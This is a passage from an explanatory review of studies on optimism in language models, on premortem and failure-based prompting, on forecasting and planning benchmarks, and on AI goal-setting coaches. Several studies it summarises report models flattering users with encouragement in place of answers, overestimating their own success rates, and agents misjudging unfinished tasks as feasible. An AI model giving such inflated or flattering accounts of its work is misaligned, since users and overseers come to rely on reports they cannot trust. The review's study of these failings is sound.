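Wang and Liu recommend that planning tools simulate obstacles, point out common causes of failure and suggest contingency plans. These features would come close to a premortem written by the assistant, but none of the participants tried one. The interviews are good evidence that people notice when a plan ignores their circumstances, but much weaker evidence that a premortem would fix the problem.

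### Encouragement in place of an answer

The complaint about compliments may be partly out of date. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested 18 models on 230 invented requests for advice. In 65 of them, the user calmly stated a goal that conflicted with a hard fact, such as a missed eligibility cutoff. They read each response, ignored the purely supportive sentences, and judged whether the rest was a proper answer.

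GPT-4o failed this test on 31% of the 65 requests and GPT-4o-mini on 52%. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on none. The people Wang and Liu interviewed probably used a model of roughly GPT-4o's generation, so a similar group today might get less empty encouragement.

A pass doesn't mean that the advice was realistic, though. A detailed eighteen-month schedule that overlooks the user's overtime would pass, because plenty of advice remains after the compliments are deleted. Ariel and Laban scored separately whether each response took the hard fact into account, and they point out that a response can contain substantial advice and still ignore a deal-breaker. The benchmark doesn't cover ordinary setbacks, such as overtime, that delay a plan but don't rule it out.

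### How OptimismBench scores a model

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) looks for optimism in the probabilities that models give. Its 60 short scenarios cover study, health habits, business, work projects, public policy and everyday life. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material for a final exam, but still finds some topics less familiar than others. The model estimates the chance that the student passes and, in a separate prompt, the chance that the student does not pass. The two answers should add up to 100%.

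The score, which the researchers call Skew, compares them:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success that the answer about failure implies. Suppose a model gives the exam user's plan a 65% chance of success and, when asked separately, a 45% chance of failure. The second answer implies a 55% chance of success, so Skew is 65 − 55 = +10. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

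They put each question to each model five or ten times, left out answers of exactly 50%, and averaged the scores over the scenarios.

| Developer | Models and average Skew |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-flash +16.6, GLM-4.5-Air +5.0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3-70B +13.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini +13.1, GPT-5.4 +10.0, GPT-OSS-120B +6.3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large +12.2, Mistral Small +9.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B +11.2, Qwen3-Next-80B +9.6 |
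| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 +10.3 |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3 +5.1, Gemini Pro 3.1 +4.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 +6.1, Claude Opus 4.6 −5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 −7.7 |

Fourteen of the 16 models scored as optimistic, and the two exceptions were Anthropic's larger models. In the two models tested with different wording, changing the scenario from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend" changed the score by less than two points, which suggests that the optimism wasn't simply sycophancy. Translating the scenarios into other languages also made much less difference than switching models.

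All 16 models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and nobody appears to have published Skew scores for those two or any newer model.

### Why a positive score isn't optimism

Removing the brackets from the formula gives:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

So the score depends only on how far the sum of the two answers is above or below 100, and swapping them doesn't change it. A model that gives a hopeless plan an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure is far too optimistic, but its Skew is zero. A model that gives 45% for success and 65% for failure rates failure as more likely, but its Skew is +10. Cho and Koshiyama introduce the problem using the example of a startup that a model rates 70% likely to succeed and 15% likely to fail. The Skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic, though most readers would call those estimates hopeful.

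This objection also matters in practice. The researchers report the two answers separately for six of the models, from a smaller set of runs. The last column of this table, which is not in their paper, averages the stated chance of success with the chance implied by the failure answer. This gives a rough idea of which way each model leaned overall.

| Model | Average answer for success | Average answer for failure | Skew | Chance of success, combining both answers |
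|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57% | 56% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 56% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 56% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 54% | 51% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48% | 56% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 49% | −7.7 | 47% |

Gemini Pro 3.1 rated failure as more likely than success, yet still counts as optimistic. The Skew scores cover a range of 21 points, but the combined estimates differ by only about five, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, supposedly the most pessimistic of the six, is in the middle of the lower group. The positive scores do show that most of these models somewhat overestimate the probability of whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama accept this for GPT-5.4-mini, attributing its score to inflation of both answers rather than to optimism. The same objection applies to the headline count of fourteen optimistic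 models.

The combined estimates also can't show whether the models are too hopeful, because the students and startups are fictional and nobody knows how often similar students and startups succeed. There is no human comparison either, so people's answers to the same pairs of questions might be just as far from 100% when combined.

This inconsistency can distort measurements of how a premortem changes a model's estimate. GPT-5.4's answers about success averaged 54%, while its answers about failure implied a 44% or 45% chance of success. If the exam user asks for the chance of success before the premortem and the chance of failure after it, the plan's estimated chance of success could fall by about ten points because of the wording alone. Asking the same question both times avoids this.

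The inconsistency disappeared when the scenario stated the odds. In 15 control questions about dice, cards and cases such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of its applicants, every model repeated the figure given in the question, and the average offset was exactly zero. This suggests that an exam user who can find a base rate should include it in the prompt. But the control questions gave the models no reason to depart from the stated figure, while the exam user would want an estimate that also reflects their own study record, which again requires judgement.

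### Training, warnings and new facts

A common explanation for why AI assistants flatter users is that companies train them to be agreeable. Developers make a chat model by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and training it further to answer users. If that training made models hopeful in general, chat models should consistently be more hopeful than their base models.

Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 such pairs and found that further training did not change Skew in a consistent direction. Skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen pairs and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama pairs. It also rose by 53.5 points in a small Gemma model and fell by 2.8 points in a Mistral model, though the Mistral base model gave a usable answer only about one time in ten.

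Skew measures whether two answers add up, so these shifts reflect consistency more than optimism. Training moved Qwen3-14B from +16.1 to −0.1, making its answers almost perfectly consistent, but moved Qwen3-1.7B from −12.4 to −21.4, making its answers less consistent. The comparison is decent evidence that training changes how models state probabilities and that the effect depends on the developer's method. The researchers suggest that the families differ because their developers rewarded different qualities, such as truthfulness or helpfulness, but they haven't tested this.

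The researchers also added a warning to the start of GPT-5.4's instructions, telling it that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asking it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, which they report as a change of 3.6 points. They conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the model's +10.0 Skew.

That conclusion compares an average estimate with a Skew score, which is a different quantity, and the researchers don't state whether the average includes the answers about failure. If it does, and both answers fell by 3.6 points, Skew would fall by 7.2, or nearly three quarters. So the warning may have improved the answers' consistency much more than the researchers suggest.

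The lower estimates are also not clearly an improvement. The warning implied that the estimates should be lower, as a premortem does, and the model lowered them. Experiments with failure-based prompts can test for improvement by scoring the estimates against real outcomes, which this test on one model could not do.

Adding facts had a larger effect than the warning. The researchers added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to each scenario, and the gap between the two versions averaged 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. In the exam scenario, one favourable sentence said the student had answered several practice questions correctly. At least some of the resulting change is justified, because a student who does well on practice questions is more likely to pass, though Cho and Koshiyama describe it as susceptibility to narrative. For the exam user, a line about last month's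 missed study hours would probably change the estimate more than a warning about optimism would, and with better justification.

However, models' estimates don't always move in the right direction when the evidence changes. In another test, researchers strengthened or weakened the evidence for an outcome in steps and checked whether the estimates rose or fell to match. Across five models, between 28% and 33% of the comparisons in English went the wrong way. If an assistant's estimate drops by a few points after the user adds a fact, the user shouldn't give the drop much weight without asking several times.

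The scores also depend on the kind of question asked. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the researchers asked each model how strongly it would recommend acting and how strongly it would recommend the alternative. Six of the seven now had negative scores, which the researchers interpret as caution. GPT-5.4 scored −37.4, but this only means that its two ratings added up to about 63 out of a possible 200, so it recommended neither option strongly. Some alternatives deserved a low rating, such as the one in the exam scenario, which was that the student should not prioritise the exam.

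### Forecasts that researchers could check

Tasks with known outcomes give better evidence of optimism. In most of these studies, a model forecasts its own work, so they are closer to the planning fallacy than to advice about someone else's exam.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming problems, and then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. The more capable Claude models seemed to overestimate by less, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. These models were clearly too optimistic, which Skew could not have shown.

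Agents also underestimate what they still need to finish a job. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on box-pushing puzzles, searches for information, software repairs and running a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run, replayed it to the same model one step at a time, and asked how much budget it still needed or whether the task had become impossible. The budget was mostly tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, but the warehouse task also had limits on money, time and storage space.

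In all 20 combinations of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget. Most of the warnings came in the last fifth of the run. If planning assistants behave similarly, the exam user shouldn't rely on one to warn them in month eleven that the plan is likely to fail.

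Models usually err toward pessimism when they forecast their own running time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or a summary. According to the paper's summary, the estimates were four to seven times too long, but this was true only of the two OpenAI models. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, later tested newer models on 222 longer tasks.

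| Study | Model | Typical forecast divided by actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Garikaparthi | GPT-5 | 6.1 |
| Garikaparthi | GPT-4o | 3.6 |
| Garikaparthi | Qwen3-8B | 0.8 |
| Garikaparthi | OLMo3-7B | 0.55 |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 3 |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.3 |

The newest models still tended to overestimate how long tasks would take, though by much less. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too long for 83% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's for 63%. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that people usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

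Garikaparthi suggests that models give human durations for work that they finish in seconds, because their training data includes a lot about how long tasks take people and they have no way to measure their own speed. The overestimates probably don't reflect caution about setbacks. The three newer models all had a median forecast of 15 minutes, although their median running times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes.

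A planning assistant has to estimate how long a task will take a person. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on this with two sets of technical tasks, helping them with prompts that included examples of how long other tasks take. On security challenges, both models ranked the tasks sensibly but consistently overestimated the time. The estimates may have been less excessive than they look, because they were compared with the times of the first competitors to solve each challenge, who were presumably faster than a typical expert. On software repairs, the estimates were bunched together and did not distinguish the longer tasks well from one another.

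None of these estimates had to allow for a person who stops working for three weeks. An assistant can set aside more than enough hours for the work and still write an idealised plan. The exam user's schedule gives each module two months at twelve hours a week, or about 104 hours. If a module takes 80 hours, that estimate is nearly a third too high. But if the user manages only eight hours a week, the module takes ten weeks, more than a week longer than planned. A premortem that only makes the assistant more pessimistic might add hours to the module without changing the assumption of twelve hours a week.

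## Experiments that ask language models to reason from failure

Researchers have tested failure-based prompts on forecasts, which they compared with what happened, and on plans, which they ran to count the errors. Imagining failure did little to improve the forecasts, but models wrote much better plans when they had specific errors to look for. Nobody appears to have tested the exam user's case, in which a model imagines that someone's long-term plan has failed.

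### A premortem prompt for forecasting questions

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Philipp Schoenegger and three colleagues compared 38 prompts. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B the same 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The questions included whether Ukraine would regain Crimea before the end of the year and whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December.

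With the control prompt, the model only had to give a probability. The premortem prompt added two scenarios set a year in the future, one in which the event had definitely happened and one in which it definitely had not. The model had to explain what led to the event or prevented it in each scenario, then give its forecast. The table compares this prompt with some of the others. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

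| What the prompt added | Change in Brier score | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | – | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Premortem with both outcomes | −0.008 | 46.9% | 15.4 |
| Scenarios in which the event does or doesn't happen | −0.007 | 44.4% | 14.7 |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | 44.8% | 15.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | 43.5% | 17.2 |
| How often similar events happened | −0.011 | 42.8% | 15.9 |
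| How many of 100 similar cases | −0.014 | 42.7% | 15.2 |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 | 45.8% | 13.7 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 47.6% | 19.9 |

The premortem's improvement of 0.008 could easily be due to chance. The researchers report a p-value of 0.77 after correcting for the number of prompts they tested. They seem to have applied the correction twice, because their other figures imply a p-value of about 0.14 before correction and 0.40 after correcting once. The result isn't significant either way. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 0.019 to a worsening of about 0.003, so the experiment rules out a large benefit on these questions. For comparison, lowering only the weak plan's rating improved the expected score by 0.044 in the earlier example of the exam user's two schedules.

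Treating the outcome as certain doesn't seem to explain even the small gain. Another prompt had the models imagine scenarios in which the event does or doesn't happen, without treating either outcome as settled. It did almost exactly as well, and so did a prompt for a list of pros and cons. Step-by-step reasoning, which involves no imagined outcome, did slightly better. The control prompt allowed the models to answer with just a number, so any prompt that made them write out reasoning first may have had a small advantage.

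The premortem also made the forecasts slightly more extreme, moving them two points further from 50% on average, although premortems are supposed to make people less confident. A direct warning about overconfidence, similar to the one Cho and Koshiyama gave GPT-5.4, did not change the models' accuracy.

### Limits of the test for personal plans

This experiment is a weak test of the premortem the exam user would ask for, mainly because the prompt had the models explain both outcomes. If explaining a failure lowers a model's estimate and explaining a success raises it, the two effects should roughly cancel out. The average forecast was 1.6 points above the control, which fits that idea, but the researchers didn't test how far explaining failure alone would have moved the forecasts.

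There was also little optimism to correct. The control forecasts averaged 45%, and nobody had drawn up a plan or had a stake in the outcome. "Success" in the prompt meant only that the answer to the question was yes, even when that was bad news, such as the company X declaring bankruptcy in 2024.

The models could also discover little by reasoning about these questions. Across all the prompts, each model's average Brier score was between 0.21 and 0.23, close to the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50% every time. A model can't work out next week's weather in France by imagining that the day turned out cold. Some questions resolved within a week, although the prompt asked the model to imagine being a year ahead. A user with a personal plan can supply facts that bear directly on the result and can change the plan after reading the reasons, but neither was possible here.

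The two-sided prompt might still suit an exam user who wants a probability, since it is less likely to skew the estimate. The success story adds little when the user wants a list of weaknesses.

### Base rates and combined prompts

The best-performing prompt in the experiment asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. A prompt to start from the historical frequency of similar events and adjust for the present case also did slightly better than the premortem. Neither result was significant in the main analysis, which accounted for all four models answering the same 100 questions. In a simpler analysis that treated every forecast as independent, both were significant after correction, and the premortem narrowly missed significance (*p* = .089). The simpler analysis overstates the evidence, because a question that happens to suit a prompt can improve all four models' scores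 at once.

These two prompts also lowered the average forecast to about 43%. If most of the questions resolved as "no", some of the benefit may have come from lower forecasts overall, without the models getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added o1 and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. One prompt combined the techniques from research on people that had looked promising: a base rate, pros and cons, the two premortem scenarios, other possible scenarios and the 100 similar cases. It improved the score more than any other prompt, by 0.009, but this could also be chance. A prompt with the premortem and the other scenarios, but no base rate, worsened the score by 0.004, which is also well within the range of chance. Base rates may help more than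 imagined outcomes, but the differences are too small to establish this.

Some prompts clearly made the forecasts worse. Telling the models to start with a prior probability and update it with Bayes' rule worsened the score by 0.030, and having them generate and compare five candidate answers worsened it by 0.033. In the second study, a prompt written by expert human forecasters, which has the model work through odds under different conditions, worsened it by 0.023, so a technique that helps people forecast may not help a model. The likelihood-ratio argument for asking about last month's study hours still holds, but the exam user can't assume that a model will apply Bayes' rule well just because the prompt mentions it.

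All the models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones forecast better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a Brier score of 0.135, compared with 0.188 for GPT-4o (lower is better), though expert forecasters still did significantly better. Lu's test is older than the current models, so it probably understates what they can do. Schoenegger and colleagues had expected better forecasts to require changes such as further training or better ways of finding information, because prompts made so little difference. A premortem might help a current model even less, since it usually reasons at length without a special prompt, or it might help more if the model is better at judging which of its reasons matter. Nobody seems to have repeated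 the experiment with current models.

### Stories set in the future

An older technique also places the model in the future, and at first it seemed remarkably successful. *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) tested it on events from 2022, because ChatGPT's training data then ended in September 2021. In mid-2023, research assistants asked ChatGPT about these events either directly or by requesting a story. For the Academy Awards, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. The assistants used each prompt 100 times.

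| 2022 Academy Award | ChatGPT-4 correct when asked directly | ChatGPT-4 correct in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the gain came because asking for a story got ChatGPT-4 to name one person. When asked directly about Best Actor, it usually declined to choose or gave several names. It named one person in 26 of the 100 attempts, and in 19 of those (73%) it chose the winner, Will Smith. For Best Actress, asking for a story seems to have improved the choice as well. ChatGPT-4 chose the winner, Jessica Chastain, in 22% of the direct answers that named one person and in 42% of the stories.

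Stories could also lead a model to give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In 100 stories, the older ChatGPT-3.5 gave Best Supporting Actor to J. K. Simmons 83 times and to the real winner, Troy Kotsur, twice. The evidence is weaker than the hundred repetitions suggest, because they cover only five awards from a single ceremony.

Pham and Cunningham then asked ChatGPT to forecast inflation and unemployment. It refused every direct request, but it supplied monthly figures when asked to write a scene in which Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, gives a speech looking back on the past year. ChatGPT-4's inflation figures were closer to what American consumers expected at the time than to actual inflation. Its figures were worse when the speaker was an unnamed economist, and also when the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The invasion was real and relevant, so adding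 a true fact to a story prompt doesn't reliably improve the model's forecast.

Later work found that stories make forecasts worse. Lu also gave the 12 models a story prompt, with the same news summaries as the direct prompt. The story was a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters discuss the question. Nearly all the models did worse with the script. o3's Brier score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 and GPT-4.1's from 0.154 to 0.184, while Qwen3-235B's improved slightly, from 0.192 to 0.187.

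The comparison somewhat favoured the direct prompt, because Lu had refined it to have the model first consider what could move the forecast and give a range. The script prompt also described the two forecasters as never wrong, which may have encouraged extreme probabilities. Even so, the results make it unlikely that storytelling unlocks a hidden ability to forecast. The early success was probably due in large part to ChatGPT's reluctance to answer direct questions and to the choice of events.

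Pham and Cunningham's stories also differ from a premortem because their prompt leaves the outcome open, whereas a premortem prompt specifies failure. The award winner in each story is the model's forecast, and repeating the prompt shows how often it produces each winner. The exam user could estimate their chance of passing by asking for twenty stories about results day and counting the passes, but premortems can't be used this way because they all end in failure. Given Lu's results, asking for the probability directly would probably work better than either kind of story.

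### Checking a plan step by step

Planning experiments have produced much larger gains than forecasting ones. *SIMMER* tests whether models can write instructions for a robot in a simulated kitchen. A model receives a recipe and a list of 77 actions and 262 objects, and writes the whole plan in advance. A program then carries out the plan and records two types of error. An immediate failure stops an action, as when the robot tries to pick up an egg while holding a bowl. A latent failure doesn't stop the action but spoils the result, as when the robot cuts raw chicken and then prepares salad on the same unwashed board. Some latent failures are irreversible, like this one, since no later step can make the salad safe.

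Long personal plans have many latent failures. If the user studying for an exam skips a week, they can still start the next week's work on time, and the damage may not show until they take the practice papers.

The researchers tried two ways of getting a model to look for errors. In one, the model wrote a draft and then reviewed it against a checklist. In the other, which they call counterfactual foresight, the model checked each step before adding it to the plan. They prompted it to work out where everything was, whether the next action was possible, what it would change and whether it would create a hidden hazard. The prompt included examples such as serving uncooked eggs or reusing a cutting board after raw meat. The table shows the average number of failures per plan over 100 cooking tasks.

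| Model | No extra checks | Review of the finished draft | Checks before each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.47 | 3.01 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.54 | 7.10 | 2.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6.15 | 5.72 | 5.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.53 | 6.76 | 5.30 |

With the checks before each step, GPT-5.4 wrote error-free plans for 54% of the tasks, up from 13%. A separate statistical test estimated 1.48 fewer failures per plan (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.97), but the averages in the table imply 2.05 fewer. The researchers don't explain the difference.

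The effect on irreversible failures was smaller. Without the checks, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.55 of these per plan. The estimated reduction in the same test was 0.18, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.35, while the main results imply a reduction of 0.25. By either figure, more than half of the irreversible failures remained. These are the errors a planner would most like to catch, since the exam user can make up for a weak week in March but not for missing the registration deadline.

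Part of the improvement may have come from extra reasoning. GPT-5.4 ran at its low reasoning setting without the checks and at its high setting with them, and Claude Opus 4.6 had extended thinking turned on only for the checks. The other four models kept the same settings throughout, so they are the fairer comparison. Failures fell by 56% for DeepSeek, 41% for Gemini, 19% for Llama and 12% for Qwen. So the checks seem to help by themselves, but probably by less than GPT-5.4's results suggest.

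Reviewing a finished draft is closer in timing to a premortem, which normally comes after the plan. This review helped the two strongest models a lot but made three of the others worse. The researchers suggest that weaker models can't criticise their own work reliably, and that the extra task interferes with the main one. The exam user would presumably use a strong model, so the strong models' results are more relevant.

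Both methods are closer to a checklist than to a premortem, because neither has the model assume that the meal went wrong. Further tests on GPT-5.4 suggest that the content of the checklist mattered a great deal. When the prompt had the model track the state of the kitchen but not look for hazards, latent failures stayed at about 1.1 per plan. When it had the model look for hazards only, they fell to 0.55. Showing the model a few examples of latent failures, without the step-by-step checks, reduced total failures from 2.86 to 1.70.

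When the researchers wrote the prompt, they knew what the program would count as errors and named several of them. Checking for known errors is a sensible way to improve a kitchen robot, but it is easier than finding an unknown weakness in a plan. For the exam user, the equivalent would be a prompt asking the assistant to check whether any study session falls in an overtime week, but a user who knew enough to write that prompt would already have found the problem.

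### Criticism that draws on recorded errors

Wang and colleagues tried to get around this by having a model collect the errors first. They built PreFlect for AI agents that search the web and use other tools. It was meant to criticise a plan before the agent acts, because an agent can't always undo a mistake such as deleting a file. They worried that criticism without evidence would be "unreliable or overly speculative", so they had an agent attempt each practice task three times and picked out the tasks where it had both succeeded and failed. A model compared the attempts and described what the failed plans had got wrong.

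After merging similar descriptions and removing narrow ones, the researchers had three general errors:

- The plan doesn't check an answer against every condition in the task.
- The plan relies on an unsuitable tool.
- The plan reads a source too superficially.

Before the agent starts a new task, PreFlect compares the plan with these errors and their examples, and revises the plan if it finds a match. The agent can also make a new plan partway through the task, which PreFlect checks the same way.

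In one task, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it planned to retrieve the site's banner image from an internet archive. PreFlect's criticism was that the agent's web tool couldn't fetch images, so the agent read the text of the archived page instead and found the answer. Unlike a generic reason for failure, this criticism depended on the agent's own tools and would have been wrong for an agent that could fetch images.

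Wang and colleagues tested PreFlect on GAIA, a set of 165 practical tasks for AI assistants, using GPT-4.1.

| Version of the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 76 (46%) |
| Agent that reflects after acting (the Reflexion method) | 82 (50%) |
| PreFlect without the recorded errors | 83 (50%) |
| PreFlect without new plans partway through | 85 (52%) |
| Full PreFlect | 96 (58%) |

Without the recorded errors, criticising plans in advance did about as well as the older method of reflecting on mistakes afterwards. The full version solved 13 more tasks. This is a useful gain, but the agent attempted each task only once, so another run might give a noticeably different figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by a similar amount with PreFlect, from 50% to 59%. But on a simpler test of 100 factual questions, Gemini answered 81 correctly whether it used PreFlect or an ordinary method of revising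 its own work.

Being able to change the plan partway through mattered almost as much as the recorded errors, and removing that ability reduced the number of completed tasks by 11. Even with a good list of past errors, the critic couldn't predict a missing web page or a tool that stopped working. Someone planning for an exam who does one premortem in October and never revisits the plan would be relying on the part of this method that worked less well on its own.

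PreFlect found a serious error in 74% of the plans it examined. The agent revised those plans before acting on them, so the figure doesn't show how many would have failed. *SIMMER* is easier to interpret in this respect, because a program counts the errors that remain. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) describes a system in which a separate model advises an agent about its next action. A classifier labeled each piece of advice by whether it warned of a failure. The label doesn't show whether the failure would have happened, so a high rate of warnings could mean either that the adviser predicts failures accurately or that it often warns of failures that wouldn't happen.

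### Avoiding harm is a different goal

*InvThink* (2025) uses "premortem" in its subtitle, but it aims to make models' answers safer. The prompt has a model list ways its answer could be unsafe, incorrect or unethical, work out the consequences of each, and set itself rules to prevent them. The model then answers within those rules. This resembles a premortem on the answer rather than on the user's plan.

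For the exam user, the method might stop an assistant from recommending four hours of sleep a night, but it could easily leave the twelve hours of study a week unchanged, because an overambitious timetable isn't dangerous. Better results on a safety test would therefore be little evidence that a model writes more realistic plans. They could even come from more cautious wording, such as advice to see a doctor added to a schedule that still has no weeks off.

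### Which parts of a life plan resemble these tasks

The successful experiments had clear rules for what counts as an error and gave the models a description of the errors to look for. Some errors in an eighteen-month study plan can also be clearly defined. An assistant with the user's calendar can check whether the planned hours fit into the free evenings, whether the last module ends before revision starts, and whether the user will have registered in time. A method like *SIMMER*'s seems most likely to help with these checks, which don't require the assistant to imagine that the user has failed.

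It is harder to predict whether the user will keep studying after a bad week, because no program can run the plan in advance and the assistant has no list of errors for this person. A failure story can still suggest possibilities, but each story is only a small sample of what the model might have written. In Reber and colleagues' basketball forecasts, comparing two forecasts of the same game typically turned up about 4 distinct points of disagreement, while comparing all nine turned up 28, with no sign of levelling off. If failure stories vary as much, one or two would give the exam user a poor idea of what the assistant treats as important.

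Recorded errors are probably more useful. The user could copy PreFlect's method by describing two courses they finished and two they dropped, then asking the assistant what the dropped courses had in common that the finished ones did not. An ordinary premortem covers only failure, so it can easily lead the user to blame something that was also present when things went well. If the user worked overtime during all four courses, overtime alone doesn't explain why they dropped two of them. Perhaps they had booked the exam early for the courses they finished, or had studied with a friend. With only four courses, the assistant could find a pattern by chance, but it would at least be working from things that happened.

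A user with no such record could use other people's, such as those on forums where candidates discuss the exam. That sample would be skewed, because someone who drifts away from a course in its fourth month is less likely to write about it than someone who studied to the end and failed. An assistant that learned about failure from such accounts would have the same bias, and might warn the user about hard questions and bad luck on the day but overlook the possibility that they never sit the exam.

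## Experiments on how people respond to AI advice and supplied reasons

An assistant-written premortem can help only by changing what its reader believes or does. Even if it lists the right reasons for failure, it doesn't help the user with the exam if they read it, agree and carry on as before. No published trial appears to have tested whether these premortems change what people with real plans believe or do.

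Several projects come close to testing this. *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025) cites the flu-plan experiment and uses AI to help people think ahead, but only about their meetings. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) compares a chatbot that gives answers with one that only encourages reflection, but the researchers chose the question. Just (2025) registered an experiment in *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners* in which chatbots take different stances while people judge ideas. Its outcomes include people's confidence and how much their assessments change, but nobody has to carry out the ideas.

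### Chatbots that help people set their own goals

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) came closest to a direct trial. In the study, 517 employed adults, nearly all in the UK and the US, set three career goals for the coming month. One group talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Another spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions on much the same topics, and a control group only typed in their goals. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress from 1 to 7.

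The coached group averaged 3.45, the questionnaire group 3.34 and the control group 3.02. The coached group scored a third of a standard deviation higher than the control group (*p* = .016), but not reliably higher than the questionnaire group (*p* = .54). Much of the benefit may therefore come from spending 20 minutes thinking about a goal, which the exam user could do on paper. This is uncertain, because the questionnaire group's advantage over the control group could be due to chance (*p* = .076).

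Nobody in the trial did a premortem. The closest thing to one was probably a questionnaire prompt about upcoming constraints. The trial also measured progress rather than realism, so someone who set three easy goals could report excellent progress. The analysis covers only the 323 people who passed the attention checks and came back, although dropout was similar in all three groups.

The coach clearly made participants feel more accountable than the questionnaire did (*d* = 0.43), and people who felt more accountable reported more progress. Schimpf and colleagues conclude that accountability is the coach's main advantage. This is plausible, but they didn't assign people to feel accountable, and those who felt more accountable may have been more motivated from the start. If they are right, a premortem that the exam user reads once in October lacks this advantage, and a monthly message asking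 how many hours they studied might help more.

An earlier experiment, *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026), separately tested different things a chatbot can do while someone makes a plan. The researchers assigned 543 people in the UK each to one of five chatbots, three of which used GPT-4o. Each person set a goal of their own, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and wrote an action plan that tied a specific action to a specific occasion. Raters then scored the plans, and participants rated how strongly they intended to act on them.

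| What the chatbot did | Action plan quality (0 to 4) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|
| Gave two fixed messages | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Led the user through scripted steps | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Scripted steps, with three tailored examples at each | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Scripted steps, with questions about missing details | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| All of these | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Tailored examples added nothing to the scripted steps, while questions about the user's own text helped a great deal. Some of that improvement follows from the design, because the questioning chatbot didn't let people move on until they had supplied the details raters would look for. Still, the comparison suggests that an assistant's premortem would work better as questions than as a list of reasons for failure, which resembles the tailored examples. Like the questioning chatbot, the assistant could ask "What will you do in a week when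 you work every evening?", and ask again if the answer is vague.

### Reading reasons or writing them

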